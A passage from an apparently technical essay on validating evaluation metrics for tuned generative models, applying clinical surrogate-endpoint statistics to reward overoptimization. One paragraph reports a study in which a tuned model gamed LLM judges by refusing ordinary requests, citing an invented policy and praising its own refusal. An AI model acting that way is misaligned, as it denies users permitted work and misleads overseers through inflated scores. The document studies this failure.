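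The inflation is harder to notice when the errors average zero at every level of quality but vary more at some levels than at others. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example in which quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Outputs within one standard deviation of the mean receive an error with a standard deviation of 2, while all others are scored perfectly. An average output would need an error of four standard deviations to get a reward of 8, which happens about once in 30,000 times. Without error, an output would have to be eight standard deviations better than average, which is vastly rarer. Nearly all outputs with very high rewards are therefore within a standard deviation of the mean and received large positive errors. As rewards climb further, the average quality of these outputs approaches 1, while a metric that shares a fixed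 fraction of the error would keep rising. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it is 1 because the better of these outputs need smaller errors to reach a high reward.)

If the errors vary most among the worst outputs, selection can do worse than picking at random. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) proved this for best-of-n selection in *Whether or Where?* and simulated it. In four of six configurations where errors were larger at low quality, quality peaked and then declined as n grew, and in the largest decline it fell below that of random choice. In one of the failing configurations, the reward still had a ranking accuracy of 82.8%.

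A reward can do well on average and still fail in this way, because selection depends mostly on the top of the reward's range. With n = 64, nearly half of the selected outputs come from the top 1%. A validation sample of 300 ordinary outputs would contain only about three from that top 1%.

### Heavy-tailed errors

An error distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme errors are much more common than in a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). An extremely high reward usually reflects both high quality and an error that raised the reward if the errors are Gaussian. If they are heavy-tailed, the reward more likely comes from one huge error and contains almost no information about quality.

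Gui and colleagues analyzed best-of-n selection when quality has an upper limit and the error is independent of quality. With Gaussian errors, quality keeps improving toward the limit as n grows. With Laplace errors, which have somewhat heavier tails, quality levels off below the limit. With still heavier tails, such as those of the Student t distribution, quality eventually returns to its average without selection. If the metric shares the heavy-tailed part of the error, the score keeps rising anyway, and eventually the whole measured gain comes from error.

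The decline may start too late for an experiment to show it. In simulations up to n = 512, quality clearly declined for t distributions with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom at all six correlation strengths tested. With 30 degrees of freedom, the tails are closer to Gaussian and quality was still rising at n = 512, although the theory predicts that it will eventually fall back to its starting point.

Kwa and colleagues showed that, under heavy-tailed error, KL-penalized training can also produce a generator that reaches any average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the base model. For example, if one output in 1,000 has a reward 1,000 points above the average and the rest are unchanged, the mean rises by one point. The mean of a related metric would also rise, so evaluators should look at the distribution of its scores as well. Best-of-n selection is less exposed to this problem. *Tail-Aware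 Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that the reward best-of-n can reach grows only slowly with n, for a class of heavy tails that excludes the most extreme ones.

Tests on real reward models suggest that very heavy tails are uncommon. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model with the reward model Starling 7B and found a roughly normal distribution. Gui and colleagues tested 13 learned reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 model-task combinations, all in programming, the responses in the top eighth by reward were correct less often than average. With Starling 7B, choosing the best of 32 programs by reward gave a success rate 16.5 percentage points lower than choosing at random. Its scores on ordinary text had looked roughly normal, so checking the score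 distribution would not have predicted this failure.

For these programming failures, the reward's ranking accuracy predicted where limiting n would help almost as well as a statistic designed for only the top of the range. Ordinary validation of a reward can therefore give useful warning that selection will fail, but validating a metric in the same way does not show whether the metric will detect the failure.

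### Outputs that the scorers rarely or never saw

Strong optimization also leads to outputs that were rare or absent when developers trained and checked the scorers. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. Two have quality 0.9 and 0.6, and each appears 49% of the time. The third has quality 0.4 and appears 2% of the time. The reward gives 60% of its weight to quality and 40% to a spurious feature. That feature is 0.2 and 0.3 for the two common outputs and 1.0 for the rare one, so the rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, and the worst output gets the highest score.

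Now add a metric that is half quality and half the same spurious feature. Before selection, quality correlates at 0.88 with the reward and 0.67 with the metric. Best-of-n selection then gives these averages:

| Outputs drawn (n) | Quality | Reward | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.743 | 0.552 | 0.504 |
| 4 | 0.844 | 0.613 | 0.556 |
| 16 | 0.762 | 0.626 | 0.591 |
| 64 | 0.537 | 0.635 | 0.659 |

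At first, selection mostly replaces the mediocre output with the good one. As n grows, the draws are more likely to include the rare output, which is selected whenever it appears. From n = 19, quality is lower than with no selection, even though the metric keeps rising.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in language models. Human labels would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller reward models learned from its choices. When the researchers selected or trained on a smaller model's score, the reference model's score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's kept rising. For best-of-n, with d now the square root of the KL divergence, the reference score followed

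$$\text{gain}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. The formula, fitted to data up to n = 1,000, correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

Gao and colleagues derived the Gaussian model's prediction for the true gain and noted that it could not produce a decline. They attributed the decline mainly to outputs unlike the reward models' training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, a reward model may keep favoring length after extra length stops helping. They also warned that reward models correlate with one another. The reference model and the smaller ones were all built on GPT-3, so the decline might have appeared sooner in human ratings.

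*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later reported a similar curve for methods that tune a generator directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a reference model with 70 billion parameters and up to 8,192 responses per prompt. They found that the highest gain selection could reach grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, multiplies that square root by only 1.4, so more data helps but with steeply diminishing returns.

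In all these experiments, a fall in the reference score exposed the problem. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found an exception in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained small LLM judges to imitate the scores of a larger one, gpt-oss-120b, then tuned generators on the small judges' scores. When the small judges gave a score without reasoning first, the generators reached nearly the maximum reward while gpt-oss-120b's scores fell. When the small judges had also learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, both scores rose.

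The improvement Liu and colleagues inspected was false. A tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B had learned to refuse ordinary requests, such as one for an essay about good habits, by citing an invented policy that banned them. In all 100 examples they checked, it refused this way and then added a note praising the refusal. Rewriting the instructions for gpt-oss-120b did not stop it from giving these responses high scores.

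Ordinary validation did not reveal the difference. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, one judge trained on the reasoning scored 85.94 for agreement with gpt-oss-120b, and a judge trained without it scored 85.99. Yet gpt-oss-120b gave low scores to the generators tuned with the second judge. Training on the reasoning apparently passed on weaknesses that did not show up on ordinary outputs. GPT-4.1 had at least some of the same weaknesses, although it was not used in the training. With GPT-4.1 as the judge on the creative-writing part of the benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, the tuned Llama model scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

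## Prentice's criterion and other tests within one comparison

A stronger check than ordinary validation is to score outputs from both the base and tuned models with the metric and have people rate the same outputs. Medical trials that record a surrogate and the outcome produce data of the same form, and statisticians have debated how to analyze such data since the 1980s.

### Prentice's four conditions

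Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed that a measurement is a surrogate only if a test for a difference between treatments on that measurement is also a valid test for a difference on the outcome. This was stricter than the standard researchers often used in the 1980s, which was that the measurement correlated well enough with the outcome. Prentice's definition applies only to the treatments in the trial. Blood pressure might be a surrogate for heart disease in a trial of two blood-pressure drugs, but probably not in a trial of cholesterol drugs. Similarly, a metric might work for models tuned on one reward and fail for models tuned on another.

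Prentice set out conditions to make the definition testable. *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) arranges them as a list of four. Let Z be 1 for an output of the tuned model and 0 for an output of the base model.

| Condition | In a trial | For a tuned and a base model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Y depends on Z | The treatment changes the outcome | People rate the two models' outputs differently |
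| 2. M depends on Z | The treatment changes the surrogate | The two models' outputs get different metric scores |
| 3. Y depends on M | The surrogate predicts the outcome | The metric score predicts the human rating |
| 4. Y does not depend on Z once M is known | Patients with the same surrogate value have the same prospects under either treatment | Outputs with the same metric score get the same ratings, whichever model made them |

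Ordinary validation tests only condition 3. Condition 1 fails whenever tuning has no effect on quality, even if the metric correctly shows none, and Buyse and Molenberghs thought that researchers might relax it. Condition 4 is the one usually known as Prentice's criterion. In symbols,

$$f(Y \mid M, Z) = f(Y \mid M)$$

Suppose an image from the tuned model and one from the base model both score 7 on a metric that overrates saturated colors. If saturation accounts for part of the tuned model's score, people will tend to prefer the base model's image, and condition 4 fails.

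If condition 4 holds, the metric can't miss a change in quality. The distribution of each model's ratings is then

$$f(Y \mid Z) = \int f(Y \mid M)\, f(M \mid Z)\, dM$$

and only the last factor differs between the models. If tuning leaves the distribution of scores unchanged, it also leaves the ratings unchanged. The reverse does not follow, because a shift in scores could raise quality for some outputs and lower it by the same amount for others. Prentice excluded that case by assumption. Buyse and Molenberghs constructed an example of it with a three-level surrogate. The treatment moves many patients from one level to another, yet 280 of 500 patients in each group have the outcome.

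Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding surrogates that meet the criterion, because the surrogate must have exactly the same relationship to the outcome under every treatment in the comparison. More recent guidance for trial protocols, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use.

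### The regression that tests condition 4

To test condition 4, evaluators can fit a regression that predicts the human rating from the metric score and the model that produced the output:

$$Y = \mu_x + \gamma M + \theta Z + \delta Z M + \text{noise}$$

Each prompt x has its own baseline μₓ, because scores are comparable only within a prompt. The slope γ is the rise in quality that goes with one more point on the metric. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, recommended first testing whether δ is zero, which would mean that the metric has the same slope for both models. If the data show no difference in slope, the analyst drops the δ term and tests whether θ is zero. A negative θ means that tuned outputs are worse than base outputs with the same score.

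The test result also depends on the shape of the regression. If quality levels off at high scores, a straight line will overpredict it there. Tuned outputs mostly have high scores, so the estimate of θ could be negative even if condition 4 holds. Freedman and colleagues warned that testing the criterion for a continuous surrogate always requires choosing a statistical model.

Raters should also not know the metric scores, or their ratings will agree with the metric because the scores influenced them. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) took this precaution in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* when they tested LLM judges of coding agents. In the main test, neither the agent nor the judge saw the bug fix on which the outcome depended.

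A result that is not statistically significant is only weak evidence that condition 4 holds, because even a small failure can matter. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives the example of a judge that passes 90% of good outputs and fails 95% of bad ones. If the judge passes only 87% of a tuned model's good outputs, a true gain of 2 percentage points can appear as a loss of 0.25 points.

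A judge that shares errors with the reward is more likely to be too lenient on tuned outputs. Suppose it rejects only 92% of the tuned model's bad outputs, and tuning lowers the share of good outputs from 66% to 65%. The pass rate then rises from 61.1% to 61.3%, so a small loss appears as a small gain. Among outputs that pass, 97.2% of the base model's are good, compared with 95.4% of the tuned model's. Evaluators would need human ratings for about 1,700 passing outputs from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap.

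### The reward can pass condition 4

If tuning acts only by favoring outputs with high rewards, the reward satisfies condition 4 exactly. This holds even though the reward seems like the worst possible metric, since tuning exploits its errors directly.

Best-of-n selection and the ideal solution of KL-penalized training both work this way. For a given prompt, each multiplies an output's probability under the base model by a weight that depends only on the reward:

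$$\pi(a \mid x) = \pi_0(a \mid x)\, w_x\big(R(x,a)\big)$$

For best-of-n without ties, the weight is n·Fₓ(R)ⁿ⁻¹, where Fₓ(R) is the share of the base model's outputs with lower rewards. For the penalized solution, it is proportional to e^(R/β). Two outputs with the same reward get the same weight, however different their quality. Tuning therefore changes how many outputs there are at each reward, but not the mix of good and bad outputs at that reward. Human ratings given R stay the same, no matter how large the reward's errors are. (This holds prompt by prompt. If evaluators pool prompts without adjusting for them, the condition can fail, because a reward that is ordinary for one prompt may be exceptional for another.)

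The earlier example with three possible outputs shows that this guarantees little. Each output has a different reward, so the reward determines the quality, and knowing which model produced the output adds no information. The other three conditions also hold. Yet the worst output has the highest reward, so strong selection raised the reward and lowered quality. At n = 18, the average reward has already risen from 0.552 to 0.626, but quality is 0.748, almost the same as the 0.743 without selection. This is nearly the cancellation that Prentice had to exclude by assumption.

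A developer who wants to use the reward as a metric must therefore first convert it into expected quality. In the Gaussian model with unit variances, an output's expected quality is half its reward, so a reward gain of 2.0 corresponds to a quality gain of 1.0. In the three-output example, the conversion replaces the worst output's reward of 0.64 with its quality of 0.4, so the converted average falls when average quality falls.

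That conversion is hard to learn from the base model's outputs, because few of them have rewards as high as the tuned model's. In the Gaussian model with β = 0.5, the tuned model's average reward is 2.8 standard deviations above the base model's. Only about 0.2% of the base model's outputs score that high, so a sample of 300 would contain fewer than one on average. Half of the tuned model's outputs score even higher. In the three-output example, a sample of 100 base outputs has a 13% chance of missing the harmful one.

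In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) measured a similar gap between language models on nearly 5,000 chatbot prompts. They set a threshold for how predictable a text must be to Llama 3.1 405B, chosen so that 90% of that model's own answers passed. Only 19% of the answers from the smaller Llama 3.3 70B passed. A conversion learned on the smaller model's answers still gave the right average for the larger one, so poor overlap need not cause an error. However, they used GPT-5 in place of human raters and GPT-4.1 nano as the judge, so they would not have detected any errors that these two OpenAI models share.

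Besides favoring high rewards, real training can alter features that do not affect the reward, because each update changes the network's weights. If a five-fingered hand and a six-fingered one have nearly the same embedding, training could make six-fingered hands more common at every reward level without changing the reward. Condition 4 would then fail for the reward too.

### The proportion of the effect explained

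Since no test can prove that θ is exactly zero, Freedman and colleagues proposed estimating how much of the treatment's effect disappears when the regression includes the surrogate:

$$PE = 1 - \frac{\theta}{\Delta Y}$$

PE is the proportion explained, and ΔY is the effect without adjustment. If condition 4 holds, θ is zero and PE is 1. If adjusting for the surrogate makes no difference, PE is 0.

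Freedman and colleagues applied the measure to a trial in which 3,806 men with high cholesterol took either the cholesterol-lowering drug cholestyramine or a placebo. After the first year, 8.8% of the placebo group and 6.9% of the drug group had a heart attack or died of coronary heart disease. The drug lowered the log odds of such an event by 0.261, or by 0.131 after adjustment for cholesterol, so cholesterol explained half of the effect. The 95% confidence interval for this proportion ran from 0.07 to 5.91, which is too wide to be useful. Freedman and colleagues concluded that reasonable precision requires a treatment effect at least four times its standard error. Buyse and Molenberghs objected that a trial with such a clear effect on the outcome hardly needs a surrogate.

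Precision is less of a problem for generative models because ratings are quicker to collect. If people prefer the tuned model in 70% of 300 independent comparisons, the result is about seven standard errors from an even split. The trouble is that PE can favor the wrong metric. In the Gaussian model, the ideal penalized solution shifts the averages but leaves the slope of Y on M unchanged, which gives

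$$PE = \frac{\gamma\,\Delta M}{\Delta Y} = \frac{\sigma_Y^2}{\sigma_Y^2+\sigma_b^2}\left(1+\frac{\rho\,\sigma_a\sigma_b}{\sigma_Y^2}\right)$$

The factor in parentheses is the inflation of the measured gain. With unit variances, PE is (1+ρ)/2, so it rises as the metric shares more error with the reward. The table uses β = 1, and true quality rises by 1.0 in every row.

| Metric | Metric gain ΔM | Quality gap at equal scores θ | PE |
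|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated (ρ = 0) | 1.0 | +0.50 | 0.50 |
| Related (ρ = 0.5) | 1.5 | +0.25 | 0.75 |
| Closely related (ρ = 0.8) | 1.8 | +0.10 | 0.90 |
| The reward itself (ρ = 1) | 2.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Closely related, noisier reward (ρ = 0.8, σ_a = 2) | 2.6 | −0.30 | 1.30 |

The unrelated metric measures the gain correctly, but its noisy scores give it the lowest PE. An output that scores 1.0 has an expected quality of 0.5 if it came from the base model, whose average quality is 0, and 1.0 if it came from the tuned model, whose average quality is 1.0. Knowing which model produced an output therefore helps to predict its quality even when the score is known, so condition 4 fails. Freedman and colleagues noticed the same problem with cholesterol, which varies so much within a person that adjusting for a single reading would leave part of the effect unexplained even if cholesterol were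 a perfect surrogate.

The last row has a PE of 1.3, although a proportion cannot exceed 1. Buyse and Molenberghs showed that PE exceeds 1 when adjustment reverses the direction of the effect. Here, tuned outputs are better than base outputs on average but worse than base outputs with the same score.

PE is the predicted quality gain divided by the true gain. The prediction, γΔM, uses the base model's slope to convert the change in the metric into expected quality. For the unrelated metric, the prediction is only half of the true gain. For a related metric, shared error inflates the score and partly offsets this underestimate, so its PE is closer to 1. With a noisier reward, the inflation more than offsets it, and the prediction is 30% too high. A PE near 1 can therefore come from two errors that happen to cancel, and they may not cancel for another reward.

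Buyse and Molenberghs recommended replacing PE with two quantities. One is the correlation between surrogate and outcome within each treatment group, which is 0.71 in every row of the table. The other is the relative effect, ΔY/ΔM, which is 1.0 for the unrelated metric, 0.56 for the closely related one and 0.38 in the last row. If the metric and quality are on the same scale, the relative effect shows the inflation directly, although a ratio from one comparison may not hold for the next.

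### The surrogate paradox

A metric can also move in the opposite direction from the outcome. *Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) introduced the term "surrogate paradox" for cases in which a treatment improves the surrogate and the surrogate has a positive effect on the outcome, but the treatment harms the outcome.

Suppose that tuning gives an image generator better composition, which the metric registers, but also makes it garble text, which the metric does not register. The metric rises by 1.0. Ratings of the base model's images show that each point on the metric goes with 0.5 points of quality, so a developer would expect quality to rise by 0.5. If the garbled text costs 0.8 points, the true change is

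$$\Delta Y = 0.5 \times 1.0 - 0.8 = -0.3$$

The regression would show the harm as θ = −0.8, but only if people had rated the tuned model's images. PE would be −1.67, which is also impossible for a proportion.

This reversal can happen even when the surrogate and the outcome correlate perfectly, according to *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016). For example, quality could equal the metric score for every base output, and the score minus 1.3 for every tuned output. The two would correlate perfectly within each model, but if the metric rose by 1.0 from the base model to the tuned one, quality would again fall by 0.3.

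*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* reviews three ways the paradox can arise, which the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele identified in 2013. One is a direct harm, such as the garbled text. Another is confounding, in which a third factor makes the surrogate and the outcome rise together. For instance, simple prompts may produce images that score high and please people. The metric then correlates with quality across prompts even if, among images for the same prompt, the higher-scoring ones are worse.

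The remaining route is a lack of transitivity, in which the treatment improves the surrogate in cases where doing so does not improve the outcome. Suppose half the prompts ask for portraits, where the metric is unrelated to quality, and half ask for complex scenes, where a one-point change in the metric comes with a one-point change in quality in the same direction. Tuning raises the metric by 3 on portraits and lowers it by 1 on scenes. On average, the metric rises by 1.0 and quality falls by 0.5.

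Chen and colleagues showed that the paradox can occur under several formal definitions of a surrogate, including the statistical definition that follows Prentice. It occurs in the three-output example, where the reward correlated with quality and satisfied condition 4, but selecting strongly on the reward lowered quality. This happened because expected quality did not always rise with the reward.

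Average quality cannot fall if condition 4 holds, expected quality never falls as the score rises, and tuning makes scores above every threshold at least as common as before. Best-of-n selection always meets the last condition for the reward, but it remains open whether quality keeps rising with the reward at the very top, where ratings of base outputs are scarcest. Even when the average is safe, individual cases can still go wrong. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) gives an example in which Prentice's criterion holds exactly and the paradox still occurs for individuals.

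### Principal surrogacy

In 2002, the statisticians Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed a definition of a good surrogate based on what would happen to the same patient with and without the treatment. As *Hard, harder, hardest* explains, their approach separates patients whose surrogate the treatment would change from those whose surrogate it would not. If the surrogate is good, the treatment should have little or no effect on the outcome in patients whose surrogate stays the same, and some effect in the others. Statisticians call the first requirement causal necessity.

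In medicine, each patient receives only one of the treatments, so, as *Informed decision‐making* notes, researchers can observe only one of the two results. But the base and tuned models can both answer the same prompt, so evaluators could select the prompts on which their outputs have equal metric scores and ask people whether those outputs are equally good.

This comparison is biased toward shared error, as PE is. In the Gaussian model, with unit variances and one independent output from each model per prompt, the tuned output is better by (1−ρ)/2 on average when the scores are equal. The unrelated metric therefore fails causal necessity by 0.5 points, while the reward itself passes. Drawing many outputs per prompt and comparing averages would reduce the noise behind this result.

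More generally, principal surrogacy is neither necessary nor sufficient for accurate prediction. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* cites counterexamples by Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim in which one surrogate predicts treatment effects reliably but fails the principal criterion, and another passes the criterion but is useless for prediction.

### Metrics measure quality without causing it

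One objection to the comparison with medicine is that a biomarker can be part of the process that makes people healthy. If a drug lowers blood pressure and lower pressure prevents strokes, blood pressure is a mediator, meaning a step on the causal path from the treatment to the outcome. A metric is computed from a finished output, so editing an image's recorded PickScore, for example, would not improve the image.

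The objection is correct about causation. Landesberg and Narayan explicitly accept it and treat a judge's score and the expensive outcome as two parallel measurements of the same response. The objection rules out the strong surrogate criterion, which requires the treatment to affect the outcome only through the surrogate. It also means that PE cannot be the share of an improvement that passes through the metric, since none of it does. A version of causal necessity can be kept as a prediction that outputs with equal scores are equally good, but not as a claim about what causes quality.

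A surrogate can satisfy Prentice's criterion without mediating the treatment's effect on the outcome. Prentice noted that a later measurement could serve as a surrogate for an earlier one that is hard to observe, and a later event cannot cause an earlier one. Mediation doesn't guarantee the criterion either. *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* (2020) shows that condition 4 can fail even if the treatment acts only through the surrogate, because the surrogate and the outcome may share unmeasured causes. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* also notes that adjusting for a surrogate in a regression is different from controlling it in an experiment.

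A metric's score and the human rating always share causes, because both depend on the features of the same output. Whether condition 4 holds depends on how tuning changes those features. In the ideal case, tuning selects outputs on the reward alone, so the reward meets the condition even though it does not cause the outputs' quality.

Prentice thought that researchers would usually need biological or mechanistic arguments as well as data to defend condition 4, and that such support could justify using a surrogate for a broader set of related treatments. Without a causal path to point to, developers rarely have an equivalent argument for a metric, so earlier evidence for the metric may not apply when they tune on a new reward, particularly one that shares the metric's backbone.

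The objection does not apply to the regression, the relative effect or the surrogate paradox, because they concern only whether the metric predicts quality. Nor does it apply to a weaker condition that Landesberg and Narayan use, which requires the converted score to be right on average for each model. This condition allows errors that cancel across outputs, so it is enough for reporting an average gain but not for judging individual outputs.

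Condition 4 also requires a score and an outcome for the same unit. Human ratings meet this requirement because people can rate the same images that the metric scores. Schultzberg points out that if the outcome is whether users keep returning to a product, tests run on separate prompts have no unit in common with it. Developers can then only compare average effects on the score and the outcome across many changes to the product, which is a different question from condition 4. Schultzberg proves that condition 4 can hold exactly within every change while effects on the score provide no information about effects on the outcome. The reverse happens with the unrelated metric in the Gaussian model, which fails condition 4 but still measures every gain correctly.

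## Whether metric gains predict real gains across many changes

Comparing one tuned model with its base model gives a single ratio of true gain to measured gain, but cannot show whether that ratio will hold for the next model. A single clinical trial has the same limit. In the 1990s, statisticians began combining many trials to measure how well a treatment's effect on a surrogate outcome predicts its effect on the true outcome.

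### One point per trial

Daniels and Hughes (1997), in *Meta-analysis for the evaluation of potential surrogate markers*, did this for HIV drugs. Their surrogate was the count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, and their outcome was AIDS or death. Fifteen trials gave them 24 comparisons between a test treatment and a control. Each comparison became one point on a graph, with the difference in CD4 count after six months on one axis and the difference in the log rate of AIDS or death over two years on the other. For the true effects in comparison i, they assumed a straight line with some scatter:

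$$\Delta Y_i = c + k\,\Delta M_i + u_i, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(u_i)=\tau^2$$

The slope k converts an effect on the surrogate into an expected effect on the outcome. If the scatter τ² is zero, the conversion is exact. The intercept c should also be zero, because otherwise treatments that don't change the surrogate would still help or harm patients on average.

The data fitted a line through the origin. Each extra CD4 cell per cubic millimeter lowered the log rate by about 0.009, so a gain of 40 cells predicts a 29% lower rate of AIDS or death. The prediction has a wide margin of error because the data scatter around the line, the slope is uncertain, and CD4 counts in the new trial are measured with error. With typical measurement error, a new drug had to beat the control by 30 to 40 cells before Daniels and Hughes could be reasonably certain of any benefit, and few of the drugs in their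 data did. When they predicted each of the 24 comparisons from the others, every result fell inside its 95% interval, but many of the intervals were too wide for this to be a hard test.

Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, proposed summarizing such a graph by the trial-level R². In its simpler form it is the squared correlation between the true effects:

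$$R^2_{\text{trial}} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\Delta M,\Delta Y)^2}{\operatorname{Var}(\Delta M)\operatorname{Var}(\Delta Y)}$$

They reported the trial-level R² next to an individual-level R², the squared correlation between surrogate and outcome among patients after adjusting for trial and treatment. In advanced ovarian cancer, they tested whether time to disease progression could stand in for survival. They accepted this surrogate because the trial-level R² was 0.94 and the individual-level R² was 0.89. In an eye disease that gradually destroys vision, they tested whether eyesight after six months could stand in for eyesight after a year. They rejected this surrogate because the values were only 0.69 and 0.48, even though both were the same measurement taken six months apart.

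A surrogate that works well in one disease may not work well in another. Oba, Paoletti and colleagues (2020) describe an analysis of 4,069 patients from 20 trials in advanced gastric cancer. It found that treatment effects on progression-free survival, a surrogate very similar to the one in ovarian cancer, were only moderately correlated with effects on overall survival.

Learning whether metric gains predict real gains takes many trials because almost any measurement can be rescaled to match the result of one. Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* that any single variable the treatment affects can be multiplied by a constant so that its average effect equals the effect on the outcome. If tuning raised human ratings by 0.5 points and average image brightness by 2 units, brightness divided by four would match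 the gain exactly. It would probably not match the gain from a second tuning run.

### Agreement on outputs and agreement across changes

For a generative model, a trial corresponds to a single change to the system, such as a tuning run, a new system prompt or a larger network. The individual-level R² corresponds to how well the metric agrees with human ratings of single outputs.

Schultzberg proves that each kind of agreement can exist without the other, using two small constructions. In one, every change raises the metric by 1 or 2 points, and a coin flip decides whether quality rises or falls by 1 point. Within each change, quality equals the metric times a fixed slope, plus noise. The slope is the change in quality divided by the change in the metric, so it is −½ when the metric rises by 2 and quality falls by 1. Prentice's criterion therefore holds in every change, but quality is as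 likely to fall when the metric rises by 2 points as when it rises by 1.

Real metrics are unlikely to flip direction at random. A slope between metric gains and real gains that varies from change to change causes a milder form of the same problem, and human ratings from one change would not reveal it.

In the other construction, each change shifts the metric and quality by the same amount, but their noise on each output is independent. Like the unrelated metric in the Gaussian model, this metric predicts every gain but fails Prentice's criterion.

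CD4 counts show a similar contrast in real data. According to Daniels and Hughes, analyses within single placebo-controlled trials suggested that the count explained no more than about 30% of the effect of zidovudine, the first HIV drug, but it predicted treatment effects fairly well across trials. They suggest this could happen if the drugs' other effects were roughly proportional to their effects on CD4 cells. They also note that noise in CD4 readings weakens the relationship more among patients than among trial averages.

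### Noise in a record of past changes

To estimate the trial-level R² for a metric, a developer needs past changes with measured effects on both the metric and the outcome. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, uses the example of a customer-support agent. The metric is the share of replies that an LLM judge marks as correct. The outcome is the share of customers whose problem is solved without human help or a second request within a week. The company measures the outcome in an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or the new version.

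Both measurements contain sampling noise. In the example, the true effects on the metric have a variance of 4 (in squared percentage points) and the noise adds 1. For the outcome, the true variance is 0.09 and the noise adds another 0.09. If the true R² is 0.6, the covariance of the true effects is 0.465, and independent noise does not change it. The observed R² is therefore

$$\frac{0.465^2}{(4+1)(0.09+0.09)} = 0.24$$

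A team that saw 0.24 might discard a fairly good metric. Subtracting the known noise variances from the denominator restores 0.6. The correction is right on average but imprecise. When Schultzberg simulated records of 200 changes with a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as signal, the corrected estimates averaged 0.53 and had a typical error of 0.17.

The correction fails if the noise in the two measurements is correlated. In Schultzberg's simulations with a true R² of 0.60, a noise correlation of 0.3 raised the estimate to 0.86, and a correlation of 0.5 raised it to 0.98. This could easily happen with generative models if people rate the same outputs that the metric scores. An unusually good batch of outputs then raises both averages, and the metric appears to predict gains better than it does. Evaluators can avoid this by using different prompts for the two measurements, although testing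 Prentice's criterion requires both measurements on the same outputs. Daniels and Hughes instead estimated the correlation from resampled patients and included it in their model.

The same doubt applies to the ovarian cancer result. Buyse and colleagues had only four trials, so they treated the hospitals in the two largest as separate units, with about 17 patients each. Both effects were estimated from the same patients, so chance differences between hospitals would make the two effects agree. A model that separates chance from true differences gave a similar R² of 0.95, but with a standard error of 0.10 instead of 0.02.

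Records can also mislead if a developer pays for human ratings only when a change has already done well on the metric. The record then covers a narrow range of metric effects, and subtracting the noise can remove more variance than is left. In one of Schultzberg's examples, the record includes only changes with an above-average measured effect on the metric, and the corrected R² comes out as 1 when the true value is 0.6. A different statistical correction can repair this, but only if the developer knows the rule it used to choose which changes to test.

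### How large a gain on the metric is enough

A team cannot tell from an R² whether to adopt a particular change. The HIV analysis's figure of 30 to 40 cells is closer to what the team needs. In *Surrogate threshold effect*, Burzykowski and Buyse (2006) proposed this kind of quantity as an alternative to the trial-level R². The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on the surrogate that makes a real benefit sufficiently probable.

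Schultzberg turns it into a rule for software. If a change's measured effect on the metric is above an upper threshold, the team ships it (releases it to users) without an A/B test. If the effect is below a lower threshold, the team rejects the change. It runs an A/B test on everything in between. If true effects follow a bivariate normal distribution, the upper threshold is

$$s^* = \mu_M + \frac{z\sqrt{v}-\mu_Y}{k}$$

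Here μ_M and μ_Y are the average effects of past changes on the metric and the outcome. The slope k is now the expected effect on the outcome per point of *measured* effect on the metric, and v is the variance in the outcome effect that remains once the measured effect is known. The value of z depends on the risk the team accepts, and is 1.28 for a 10% chance that a change at the threshold brings no benefit.

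For the support agent, the average effects are 0.5 and 0.05 points, and the metric's effect has a standard error of 1 point. The slope is 0.465/5 = 0.093, and the remaining standard deviation is 0.216. The threshold is then

$$0.5 + \frac{1.28\times 0.216-0.05}{0.093} \approx 2.94$$

So the judge's pass rate must rise by nearly 3 points before the team can ship without a test, and the predicted benefit of a rise that large is only 0.28 points. The table shows how the result depends on R² when the accepted risk is 10%.

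| Trial-level R² | Threshold to ship | Ship | Reject | A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 points | 3% | Under 1% | 97% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 points | 14% | 6% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 points | 27% | 16% | 57% |

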